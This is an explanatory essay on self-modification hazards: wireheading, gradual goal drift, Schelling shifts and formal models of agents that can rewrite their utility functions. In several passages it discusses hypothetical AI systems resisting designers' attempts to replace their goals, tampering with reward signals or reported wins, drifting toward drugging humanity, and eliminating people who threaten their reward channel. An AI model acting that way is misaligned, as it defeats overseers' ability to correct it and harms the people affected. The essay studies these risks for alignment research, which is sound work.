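# Harmful attractor states in self-modification: wireheading and goal drift

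## The fear and the two cases behind it

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own motives, reasoning, memory or code. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person or an AI system. Most such changes would presumably be improvements, at least in the agent's own view. The fear is that some of them lead to a state that the agent would have rejected beforehand and will not leave afterwards. Most of that fear comes from two hypothetical cases.

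In one case, a man owns a device that sends current into the reward center of his brain, the circuitry that makes a meal or a friend's company feel worth seeking out again. He tries it out of curiosity, and it feels better than eating, so he skips lunch and presses the button again. By evening he is hungry, but the hunger doesn't bother him while the current is on. Over the following days he weighs eating, sleeping and answering the telephone against pressing the button, and he picks the button each time until he starves, even though he has food in the kitchen.

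In the other case, a doctor can adjust her own mind from a control panel. She wants her patients to get well. After a child dies on her ward she cannot sleep, so she turns her grief down a little, and the next week she works better. Then she turns up the satisfaction she takes in good administration, because her clinic is badly run. She also turns down her guilt about the patients she has to refuse, because it exhausts her. Any colleague would accept her reasons. Thirty changes later, she runs an efficient practice that takes only easy and profitable cases. When she reads her old diary, she finds her former self sentimental and has no wish to be that person again.

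The man is wireheading, which means he triggers his own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives much the same definition and extends the term to counterfeiters, who print money without producing any of the goods it measures, and students who bribe a teacher for a grade.

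The doctor's case is goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues, through many steps that each look small. Drift is harmful when it changes a final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. If the doctor had only stopped prescribing a drug that didn't work, her goal would still have been her patients' recovery. A final goal can also change without anyone altering the agent's motives. Yampolskiy describes an agent whose reward function depends on a particular picture of the world. When the agent learns more and revises that picture, the old function may no longer fit it. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, lists "representation drift" beside "motivation drift" as a source of goal change.

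Wireheading happens in one large step and drift in many small ones, which affects the chance of stopping in time. Before the man presses the button, he can consider everything he would gain and lose, and refuse, but the doctor only ever has the next adjustment to consider.

The two cases can also combine. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, grants that permanent bliss looks unappealing to most people now. But he imagines someone who has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. From that slightly happier state, bliss looks less repellent, and the person edits again. Small edits then lead to the same state that the man with the button reached in one step. This story depends on each edit making the next one more attractive, but someone who already feels well has less reason to edit again, so the sequence might stop.

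### Attractors and basins

An attractor state is a condition toward which repeated changes lead and which, once reached, tends to persist. A toy calculation makes the idea exact. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to pleasure as against everything else they care about, and suppose that each edit moves *w* halfway to 1:

new *w* = (*w* + 1) / 2

Someone who starts with a weight of 0.2 goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9. The remaining distance to 1 halves with each edit, and after ten edits it is less than a thousandth. A start at 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and a start at 0.7 gives 0.85 and 0.925. Every starting weight ends up near 1. If a friend talks the person back down to 0.4, the next two edits bring the weight to 0.7 and 0.85, so the interruption only delays the approach to 1 slightly.

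The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which repeated changes lead to the same attractor state. Under this rule, the basin is the whole range from 0 to 1. Other rules create two basins with a border in the middle. Suppose each edit moves a person above 0.5 halfway to 1 and a person below 0.5 halfway to 0. Two people who start nearly alike, at 0.52 and 0.48, then move apart without being able to feel the border between them. The first goes to 0.76, 0.88 and 0.94, and the second goes to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06.

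The weight moves toward 1 because the rule makes it do so, so the arithmetic doesn't prove anything about minds. If each edit moved the weight up or down at random, the person's goals would still drift, but in no particular direction, and they might well drift back. It therefore matters a great deal whether real edits tend to go in one direction.

One candidate for such a pull arises in ordinary thinking, without any self-modification. *Beyond Hardcoded Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on cognitive bias, treats the mind as a system that runs simulations and learns from them as if they were experience. When a person expects a certain thought to be rewarding, having the thought brings some of the reward, and this strengthens the expectation. In the essay's example, the author daydreams that his best friend of fifteen years attacks him with a frying pan, and afterward likes the friend less,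 though the friend has done nothing. The essay compares the way minds get stuck to water running down a hill and collecting in puddles. Its support is introspection, so it offers a reasonable guess about how a mind could reinforce its own thoughts, but not much more.

Greg Egan's short story *Unstable Orbits in the Space of Lies* (1992) uses the same vocabulary. In it, people have begun to involuntarily absorb the convictions of those around them, and a city has split into basins, each with its own creed. The narrator, who wanders between them, knows that if he walked into Chinatown he would adopt the local values and be "perfectly happy to stay that way for the rest of my life." He would rather die than join any of them, but he adds that this is true at least where he is standing now. The story is not evidence, but that remark illustrates the difficulty, which is that his horror of the attractors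 lasts only as long as he stays outside them.

### Why the error resists correction

Suppose the doctor prescribes the wrong dose. When the patient gets worse, the doctor notices and corrects the dose, because the mistake didn't change her wish to make the patient well. But an edit to her own feelings can weaken the ones she needs to notice a mistake. When she turned down her guilt, she made it easier to refuse patients, and she also removed the feeling that would have alerted her that she was refusing too many.

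She has lost nearly everything by her original standard, which is the set of goals she held before any edit. But when she sits down at the panel to consider the next edit, she uses her current standard, the goals she holds at that moment, and by that standard there is nothing to repair.

A real program, Eurisko, did something similar on a small scale. Douglas Lenat built it in the late 1970s to search for interesting discoveries, and it could change its own rules and goals. As Yampolskiy retells it, Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it inert in the morning. Eurisko had rewritten its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as highly as making discoveries, which meant it could succeed by doing nothing. Lenat could see the failure because Eurisko couldn't change the standard he judged it by, and he fixed it by separating the reward function from the code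 that the program could modify. This is an anecdote about one old system, and Yampolskiy's only other historical example of machine wireheading comes from the same program.

In some harmful states, a person still wants to get out but can't. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on making people more intelligent through brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of clinical depression, in which patients say they want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but don't know how. They still judge their state by their original standard, so they can ask for help and will welcome it. The doctor would refuse help after her thirty changes, because she would no longer hold the standard she started with.

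### Disabled minds and competent ones

The same essay classes both depression and wireheading as "behavioral attractors", and describes a patient who pressed the button of an electrode in her thalamus so much that she neglected her obligations. More usefully, it divides attractors by their effect on ability. Some disable the person, lowering their ability to get things done in many areas of life at once, while others change the person's aims but leave them competent.

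The author is interested in alignment, the problem of making a powerful mind pursue the aims it should. For that problem, a disabling attractor seems less consequential, because a mind that has become bad at nearly everything cannot impose its aims on anyone. Even if the man with the button had been the most capable person alive, he would have stopped being a danger to others the day he took to pressing it. The doctor, by contrast, keeps her skill, license and reputation and puts them to a new use. The essay's example of a competent attractor is a loss of empathy for people outside one's group. A person can lose much of this empathy and remain very good at their job, and the essay says that both genes and culture already incline most humans toward losing it.

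This argument holds up as a claim about danger to other people, but it doesn't address the harm to the man himself, who is dead. The sorting is also shakier than the reasoning behind it. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* lists sunk costs, narcissism and confirmation bias among the disabling attractors, yet narcissists run companies and people prone to confirmation bias hold high office. The author expects most bad attractors to be disabling, but gives no count or model, and concedes in a footnote that calling an attractor bad at all requires a better theory of agents. Even if the expectation is right, it is less reassuring than it seems, because the minds still acting on the world will be those whose attractors didn't disable them. The author admits to having no tools for attractors that are hard to predict in advance.

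Wireheading may leave a machine competent rather than disabled. Yampolskiy collects scenarios in which a machine subdues or kills everyone who might interfere with its reward channel, or converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger number representing its reward. Both scenarios assume a machine that plans to secure future reward. A machine that pursued only the next pulse would behave like the man and let its power supply run out. Conversely, gradual drift can end in inactivity, as with Sotala's imagined person, who drifts through small edits into a bliss in which they do almost nothing. Whether an attractor leaves an agent disabled or competent is therefore a separate question from whether the agent reaches it in one step or many.

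A competent attractor can also grow out of a virtue. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* worries about a kind person who becomes vastly more capable without ever having made a specific commitment to the people who exist now. The commenter argues that this kindness could easily turn into some form of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much well-being as possible, and that under nearly every form of it, the atoms in living people's bodies would have a better use. Someone replying accepts this for a mind that wants only to maximize pleasure, but doubts it for a mind that grew from kindness, since killing people is unkind. They disagree about what kindness becomes when a kind person grows far more intelligent, which nobody has observed.

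### Humans, uploads and AI systems

The argument so far applies to any agent, biological or digital, that can change what it wants and then judges the next change by its new wants. Enhanced humans, uploads (minds copied from a brain into a computer) and AI systems could all meet that description, though they differ in how much of themselves they could change and how often.

Biology has so far mostly prevented people from changing what they want. Yampolskiy notes that people can choose goals at the level of ideas but cannot directly access the neural machinery underneath, and he expects science to change that. Sotala counts unmodifiable desires among the constraints that keep humans recognizably human. To illustrate what happens when a constraint is removed, he describes an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman ran in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with all the raw materials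 it needed for copying, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. Because the strands no longer had to do anything except replicate, the fastest copiers came to dominate. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220.

The RNA changed through selection among rival strands, not because any strand edited itself. The experiment is therefore less relevant to one doctor alone with her panel than to a population of competing minds, where those who cut away the most might displace those who held back. Sotala also considers this threat, in which someone else will make the edit if you refuse it.

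*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* presents a fairly hopeful view of enhanced humans, on the ground that better introspection would keep their values stable. An upload would have the same human starting point, but its whole mind would be data, so an edit that now requires surgery would require only a change to a file. AI systems lack the human starting point. A reply in the discussion of the essay claims, without offering any measurements, that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, would fall into far worse attractors under self-modification than people would.

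They could also make many more edits. A person who edited herself once a month for eighty years would make fewer than a thousand. *What I Think, If Not Why*, an essay on what a safe self-improving AI would require, calls for a guarantee that the system's values will survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

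## How small edits add up to a different goal

The doctor at her control panel made thirty changes, and any colleague would have accepted her reasons for each one. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a thought experiment called Murder-Gandhi to explain how such a series can go wrong. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is still a pacifist when he considers the offer, and he knows people would die.

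Gandhi's next offer is the same $1 million for taking a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. A man with 99% of Gandhi's pacifism won't kill anybody, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives, so he accepts. He can then repeat the deal as often as he likes. Suppose that after careful thought he decides to stop at five pills, because 95% is the lowest level at which he feels sure he would remain a pacifist in practice.

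He takes the five pills. The choice about a sixth then belongs to 95%-Gandhi, who minds violence a little less than the original Gandhi did. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but going down to 90% seems about as harmless to him as going down to 95% seemed to the original, so he takes five more. 90%-Gandhi reasons the same way about 85%. After a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance left, and in Alexander's story he rampages through the streets of Delhi.

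The story assumes that each Gandhi, like the doctor, judges the next edit by his current standard. None of the Gandhis has to be wrong about the pills in front of him. Each loses only as much pacifism as he is willing to lose, but he measures the loss from his current level, which drops with each edit.

Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work like this whenever changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rule should change. He gives the example of playing a computer game when he means to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, the next ten minutes of play seem far more valuable than ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until 12:10. The same thing happens at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. The passing of time changes his priorities, as the pill changes Gandhi's. Gandhi never recovers his old priorities, but the player has his back by morning and regrets staying up.

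### Schelling shifts

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to AI systems that improve themselves. A Schelling shift happens when an agent changes some part of itself and fails to foresee that its next version will be readier to change the same part further. (The name comes from the economist's term "Schelling point", which Alexander uses for an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line.)

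Suppose an AI system spends a lot of time checking whether its decisions could hurt anyone, and wants to decide faster. It is certain that it would still never hurt anyone if it were only 95% as reluctant to, so it cuts its reluctance to 95% and intends to go no lower. The new version also wants to decide faster, and it allows itself the same 5% cut from its own level. That leaves 95% of 95%, or 90.25% of the original reluctance, which is below the limit the first version set.

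The post's author gives several reasons why an agent might not foresee this. The agent would have to know how changing one of its motives affects its willingness to change that motive again, and know this about a future version of itself that is more intelligent than it is now. An edit also might not affect later choices until ten rounds afterward, so a ban on editing the same motive twice in a row wouldn't help.

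Good behavior in the meantime wouldn't prove much either. In one of the post's examples, an AI system tries to understand human well-being and finds that its predictions improve when it pays slightly more attention to brain chemistry and slightly less to purpose and meaning. It is wary of going too far, but the wariness wears off over many rounds. Nothing bad happens until the system is powerful enough to give the whole human race a pleasure drug, which it then does. The author, who was new to the field, admits that the examples "might be a little ridiculous". They illustrate a possible mechanism, and the post doesn't report any system in which it occurred.

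### When the slope runs to the bottom

Alexander's Gandhi and the AI system above drift at different rates, and slightly different rules would stop them from drifting. The comparison here starts with a reluctance of 100 and applies four rules for how much of it each self is willing to lose.

| What each self accepts | After 1 round | After 2 | After 14 | After 45 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
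| A loss of 5 points | 95 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0, after 20 rounds |
| A loss of 5% of what remains | 95 | 90.25 | 48.8 | 9.9 | Ever closer to 0 |
| Half the previous loss, starting from 5 points | 95 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | Ever closer to 90 |
| Nothing lower than 5 points below the original | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Under the Murder-Gandhi rule, Gandhi loses 5 of his original 100 points of reluctance to murder each round, so he has none left after 20 rounds. If he instead loses 5% of what remains each round, the losses shrink as his reluctance does. His reluctance falls below half after 14 rounds and below a tenth after 45, but never quite reaches zero. Even so, a tenth of his pacifism may not be enough to prevent a murder.

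If the accepted loss instead halves each round, losses of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on never total more than 10 points, so the reluctance settles near 90. A mind might behave like this if it grew warier as it noticed how much it had already changed, or if each further edit offered less benefit. A mind that measures every loss against its original standard stops after one round, because that round uses up all the loss it will accept.

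The outcome depends on whether the accepted losses add up to the whole, which can happen even if each loss is smaller than the last. If the whole is 100 points and the losses are 5 points, then a half of 5, then a third of 5, then a quarter, they will add up to 100 after about 272 million rounds. No human will ever make that many edits, but *What I Think, If Not Why* asks for a safe AI system to survive a billion, and over that many edits, losses that look negligible for a very long time can still add up to the whole.

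The losses could also grow. Alexander keeps the tolerance fixed at 5 points, but as Gandhi comes to care less about pacifism, he might well accept bigger cuts. If the accepted loss doubled each round, he would be down to 25 points after four rounds and would lose the rest in the fifth.

### Random and directed change

Gandhi's reluctance only ever goes down because someone pays him to lower it and nobody pays him to raise it. Without that payment, his reluctance would not decline, even if each successive Gandhi judged by his own current standard.

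Suppose instead that each edit moves a goal by one unit in a direction set by a coin toss. After 100 edits, the goal will typically be about 10 units from where it began, because most of the edits cancel out. (The average squared distance equals the number of edits, so the typical distance is the square root of that number.) If every edit had moved the goal in the same direction, it would be 100 units away. After 10,000 edits, the distance would be about 100 units with random directions and 10,000 with a single direction.

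A weak push in one direction is hard to detect early. If each edit moves the goal one unit, and 55 in every 100 go one way while 45 go the other, the goal moves 10 units on average over 100 edits. Chance alone typically moves it that far, so the push would be hard to identify from the record at that point. By the 10,000th edit, the push has moved the goal about 1,000 units, and chance accounts for only about 100. A mind that inspected its early edits, found no worrying pattern and stopped looking could therefore miss a large change in its goal.

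Random changes can also be harmful if they can lead to a state that the agent never leaves. Suppose Gandhi's reluctance starts at its maximum of 100, and he takes pills that randomly strengthen or weaken it by one point. If he refuses all strengthening pills once it reaches zero, he will eventually get stuck there. This takes about 10,000 pills on average, compared with 100 if every pill weakens his reluctance.

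### Other ways a goal can change

Gandhi knows that he is changing his motives, but an agent's effective goals can also change without the agent intending it. This happens in two of the four kinds of goal change that Herd and colleagues distinguish.

In motivation drift, an agent learns to want new things. People learn to value whatever has reliably led to a reward, which is how they come to want money for its own sake. Herd and colleagues point out that the same process leads people to collect stamps while their neighbors go hungry.

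In representation drift, an agent's goal stays the same but its understanding of that goal changes. Someone who wants to protect pets will start protecting cows if they decide that cows are pets. An AI system that has been making people happy in conventional ways might come to understand happiness differently and conclude that forcibly giving people heroin would produce more of it.

Both deliberate kinds are forms of wireheading. An agent that hacks its motivation changes its reward system so that rewards come easily. An agent that hacks its representations keeps its goals but gives itself a false picture of the world in which they are satisfied. If it values bunnies, for example, it might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

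A remedy for one of these changes can make another more likely. A designer worried about motivation drift might write the goals in by hand and forbid any change to them. The agent's behavior would then depend on how it interprets those fixed words as it learns more. Gandhi could stay 100% reluctant to murder and still become dangerous by gradually narrowing what he counts as murder.

Letting values spread by association, as they do in people, gives some protection against this. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a Christian who helps the poor because of their faith, then loses it but keeps helping because helping has become worthwhile in itself. But the same flexibility also lets goals drift, and it lets value spread from real bunnies to simulated ones. Herd and colleagues reasoned their way to this dilemma from human psychology and did not measure how often any of the four changes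 would occur.

An AI system might also change its goals by building a replacement for itself. In *Value drift threat models*, Garrett Baker imagines a highly capable system that training has left with a thousand different desires, one of which is genuine care for humans. The system builds a successor, which builds another, and each has a somewhat different mixture of desires. Baker expects the desires for power, tool-making and greater intelligence to survive, because they are useful in almost any environment. Care for humans is less likely to survive, since each successor has its own idea of what it means, and once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them pushes them back toward it.

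This would push change in one direction, which random drift does not do. Baker gives no rate, but if each successor kept, for illustration, 95% of its predecessor's care, the second rule in the table would apply, and less than half would remain after 14 generations. Meanwhile, the desire for power would stay near full strength because the environment kept rewarding it.

Baker adds that a mind may be a poor judge of its own values when it has to write them down. People care a great deal about fun, but when they write moral philosophy and have to justify everything, they tend to describe a world without much fun in it. An AI system writing the goals of its successor could likewise leave out things it still cares about.

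If the system notices that its goal is changing, it might stop the change. It might also approve and see the change as moral progress, as people now see the shift that led their societies to condemn slavery. Or it might want to stop but be unable to, like an addict trying to quit heroin.

The argument's weakest assumption is that nothing protects the care for humans. A system that cared about people above all else would have a strong reason to check its successors for this fault, and the power and intelligence to do it. But in Baker's scenario, that care is only one desire among a thousand. Seth Herd, replying to Baker, expects at most a system's most central goal to be stable in this way, and says nobody has any idea whether its other goals would be. If Herd is right, whether care for people survives may depend heavily on whether it is the central goal.

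Goals can also shift as a side effect of an edit meant to change something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has warned that people who upgraded their own brains by trial and error might upset their emotional balance and not notice their goals shifting slightly each time. Such a person wants only to be more intelligent. They might keep a backup of their earlier mind, but they would have to notice something was wrong before using it.

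In Sotala's story, a person reaches bliss through a series of small self-edits. That person might stop early, since feeling better leaves less reason to edit again. Sotala's partial answer is that the option to edit is always available, and anyone who is still sometimes unhappy will envy the people who never are.

Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the temptation fades. If the first edit comes after a month and each wait is twice as long as the one before, ten edits would take 1,023 months, or about 85 years. Most people would die before they finished, but an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would need only about a month.

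### What foresight would have to do

So far, each self has considered only the next edit. If Gandhi could foresee the whole series, he would see that the first pill leads to the hundredth, and that the offer amounts to becoming a murderer for $100 million. He could then refuse at the start. Alexander observes that this seems a pity, because 99%-Gandhi would be almost indistinguishable from the original, and Gandhi could gain the first million with very little change. Alexander would rather have Gandhi commit in advance to a limit, which Alexander calls a Schelling fence.

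The legal scholar Eugene Volokh examines a similar question about laws in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2002). He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you like makes other people materially more likely to make a later decision you oppose. He argues that such slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple enough preferences, since a measure unpopular today would still be unpopular tomorrow. But real voters are busy, and may reasonably ignore a change too small to be worth their attention. A mind that makes thousands of edits to itself could ignore small ones for the same reason.

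Gandhi is in a worse position than Volokh's ideal voters, however. They are protected because passing one law doesn't change their preferences about the next, whereas the pill works by changing his preferences. Being rational about the pill in front of him isn't enough, because he also has to predict what he will want after taking it, and what he would want after the next one.

If every Gandhi could do this perfectly, the slide would stop almost at once. Alexander's premise is that each Gandhi will accept a loss of at most 5 points. If he takes one pill at a time, we can work backward from the bottom. A Gandhi with 5 points left will give them all up. A Gandhi with 6 will refuse the next pill, because he knows it would turn him into the man with 5, who will go on to zero, and a loss of 6 is too much. Anyone between 7 and 11 will slide down to 6 and stay there, so the Gandhi at 12 refuses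 for the same reason, as does the one at 18. The stopping places come at every sixth point up to 96. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops, without swearing an oath.

This result is fragile because it requires every Gandhi to predict his successors correctly, and to be right that they will predict theirs. If 96%-Gandhi turns out to tolerate a loss of 6 points rather than 5, he takes another pill and drops to 90. The original Gandhi has then lost 10 points, twice what he was willing to lose, because he misjudged one later self by one point.

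Foresight also doesn't protect an agent's goals if the payment for changing them is large enough. A commenter on *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* asks whether a perfectly rational alien would need to worry about slippery slopes. The replies suggest that drifting values wouldn't lead it down one, but that someone could recreate the slope by offering it large rewards for changing its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Gandhi plans to spend the money on saving lives, so he might foresee everything and still accept if $100 million would save more people than he would go on to kill.

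One commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* doesn't think value drift is a key problem, because almost any AI system would itself want to avoid it, so researchers don't need to solve it in advance. The commenter makes an exception for systems that start out much less intelligent than people and improve themselves, but would rather nobody built those.

Another commenter is less sure that values will stay the same. A mind that reflects on its values may find that some conflict and revise them to be consistent, in which case the original values were arguably mistaken and the change was correct. The commenter also suspects that an AI system can't be both fully general and immune to drift.

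The post's author agrees with the first commenter that an aligned AI system would want to keep its values, but doubts that wanting to is enough. A system about as intelligent as a person could believe that a small change was safe and be wrong, especially when it had to predict the judgment of a more intelligent version of itself. The author's argument seems better, because the first commenter has shown only that such a system has a motive to look ahead, not that it could do so as accurately as the backward calculation requires.

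A more intelligent system would presumably predict better, but it would have to become more intelligent first. This difficulty comes up in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013). In this thought experiment, a person becomes more altruistic through a series of plausible steps, until his concern extends absurdly far. Armstrong uses it to criticize coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they were more intelligent and more like the people they wish to be.

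Yudkowsky replies that he would show the series to the AI system as an example of what not to do. He then imagines the system asking which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. Another commenter answers that he isn't intelligent enough to say, and asks the system to make him a little more intelligent. The system agrees, and asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe. Elsewhere in the *Mahatma Armstrong* discussion, one person says things went wrong at the very first step, and another says it was at the last.

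One commenter there proposes complete foresight as the solution. Before changing a person's values, the AI system would work out every later change that would follow, and it wouldn't make the first change if the person disliked the final result. The commenter acknowledges that this would protect a racist's values just as effectively as Gandhi's pacifism. A committed racist who foresaw that learning more would cure him of racism would dislike that result and refuse to learn.

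A cautious AI system that couldn't predict the long-term effects of its edits might decide not to edit itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the common assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves, and argues that their incentives are more complicated. But the system might not be the one deciding. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* raises the concern that an organization racing its rivals would let its AI system make small changes to its own values to improve performance, out of fear that a rival was already doing the same.

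## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent that could foresee where a series of edits to its goals would lead might refuse the first one. Several researchers have tried to prove when it would. Most start from Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from change.

An agent considering a new goal has to judge the change by its current goal, because it hasn't adopted the new one yet. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books, which a malicious arsonist might talk into wanting to burn them. While the agent still loves books, it can see that its later self would destroy them, so it has good reason to guard against the change. Omohundro adds that even a subtle shift in goals would spoil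 all the agent's future behavior from its present point of view. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they edit anything.

The argument assumes that the agent has definite goals to protect. Omohundro thinks agents will come to have them, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expects a system that inspects itself to try to remove such loops and end up with an explicit utility function. Humans mostly don't have such definite goals. The doctor with the control panel wanted her patients to recover, her clinic to run well and her nights to be bearable, but she had never settled how much each counted, so she had no written goal to check an edit against.

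### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which is what it observes next. The history *h* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A utility function *u* gives each history a score between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The next step's score counts γ times as much as the current one, the score after that counts γ² times as much, and so on. The discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to pick an action for each history.

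To model self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into a part that acts on the world and a part that determines what the agent will be at the next step. In policy modification, the agent picks its next policy πₜ₊₁. In utility modification, it picks its next utility function *u*ₜ₊₁, and its behavior changes accordingly. An agent that wants to stay as it is picks the same policy or function again. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstate what a real agent could do by letting it make any edit at any time, because an agent that behaves well with unlimited power to edit itself will also behave well with less. They also count accidental changes as edits, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

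Before acting, the agent estimates *Q*, the total score it expects to follow from an action. The three kinds of agent calculate it differently:

Hedonistic: *Q*ʰᵉ(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u*ₜ₊₁(*h*′) + γ *V*ʰᵉ(*h*′, π) ]

Ignorant: *Q*ⁱᵍ(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ *V*ⁱᵍ(*h*′, π) ]

Realistic: *Q*ʳᵉ(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u*ₜ(*h*′) + γ *V*ʳᵉ(*h*′, πₜ₊₁) ]

Here *h*′ is the history one step later, E is an average over the percepts the agent might receive, and *V* is the value of continuing from there. The hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use the current function *u*ₜ for every later step. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy π will continue to choose its actions however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent accounts for the fact that its successor's policy πₜ₊₁ will choose them.

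### The chess player's choice

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a command instead of a move.

Suppose the agent currently wins 80% of its games and scores a win as 1 and anything else as 0. After the edit it would have no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, so suppose it would win only 10%. Each agent makes a different comparison, shown here as an average score per game.

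| Agent | Keeping its goal | Editing its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Edits |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either, so it may edit by accident |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Refuses |

Discounting doesn't change which option each agent prefers. If each game is one step and γ is 0.9, the hedonistic agent's total is 10 with the edit and 8 without it. For the realistic agent, the edit takes effect from the next game, so the total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 with the edit and 8 without it.

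Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, they show that switching to a function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy after any history. The edit yields a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. The theorem assumes only that scores have an upper limit and that the agent can install such a function. It still holds if the hedonistic agent predicts its own later behavior correctly. The chess player could know that it was about to lose nine games in ten and would still make the edit, because it would score the losses as 1. Predicting the results of an edit therefore protects the agent's current goal only if the agent also judges those results by that goal.

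For the ignorant agent, two policies provably have exactly the same value if they take the same actions in the world and differ only in one edit. The theorem requires the utility function and the available policies to be modification-independent, meaning that they depend on what has happened in the world and not on the record of past edits. Under these conditions, the agent has no reason either to edit itself or to avoid doing so.

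The theorem for the realistic agent is the one that supports Omohundro. It assumes that the agent's beliefs and its original utility function *u*₁ are modification-independent, and that its first policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic formula. Then, on every history that the agent actually reaches, its later policies do exactly as well by the original function as its first policy would have done:

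*Q*₁ʳᵉ(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁ʳᵉ(*h*, π₁(*h*))

The proof is by induction. If the agent at step *t* acts optimally by *u*₁, it won't choose a successor that would act worse after even one possible percept. The agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, so such a flaw would lower the successor's average score. The successor it chooses must therefore be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice. The agent can still make edits that leave the score unchanged, such as one that makes it compute faster.

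Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that agents won't choose to change their utility functions under some usual assumptions. His result assumes that an agent edits itself only for a strict gain, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends because editing takes effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that some optimal policy doesn't modify the agent. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. This matters more for safety because a designer can't choose which optimal policy the agent will follow.

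The realistic agent protects its original goal even if that goal was a mistake, so it will resist its designers if they try to replace a wrong utility function. If they built it to learn its values by gradually changing *u*₁, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

### The starving man as an agent

The man with the electrode doesn't fit neatly into any one of these types. When he first presses the button, out of curiosity, he resembles the ignorant agent. He expects to try the current and then go to lunch, because he assumes his ordinary self will make the later decisions. If he pressed it because he knew he would soon be content with anything, he would be hedonistic. If he were realistic and cared about meals and friends, he would foresee neglecting both and would not press it.

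A realistic man who cared only about how he felt would press it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and reserve the word "wireheading" for it. An agent wireheads when it corrupts the reward or evidence that reaches it, which it can do without editing its goals. Their theorem doesn't rule this out. The realistic chess player won't change its utility function, but it might still rig the chess program to report wins. If its utility function adds up the reported rewards, rigging the program is a very effective way to increase that total.

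Omohundro makes the same distinction using a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. A robot whose goal is to maximize the count can raise it without playing, but a false count doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win games. Hibbard proposes to build the second kind of agent by having it first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. His proposal doesn't settle which kind of agent a person is, though the man's behavior suggests that at least some of what he pursued was an internal signal rather than an outcome in the world.

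But a realistic pleasure-seeker would still stop to eat, since starving ends the pleasure. The man has food in the kitchen, so something else must explain why he starves. He might not foresee his death, or he might discount the future so heavily that losing later pleasure hardly matters to him. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, an hour of pleasure thirty days away is worth about 4% of an hour of pleasure now.

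Real minds mainly violate the assumption that an agent knows how each edit will affect its later choices. Nobody knows this about their own brain, and Everitt and colleagues say that future work should replace the assumption with a way of learning the effects. People also seem to mix the three types. Someone who takes up opera because she expects to love it in a year has a hedonistic but harmless reason, since she is partly judging the change by a taste she doesn't have yet.

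### Agents that are nearly rational

The theorem about realistic agents also requires perfect optimization. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) asked how much value an agent can lose if it optimizes slightly imperfectly. They studied four imperfections. They measured the loss at each step as the difference between the future value the agent could still attain and the future value it will attain, using the correct utility function for both.

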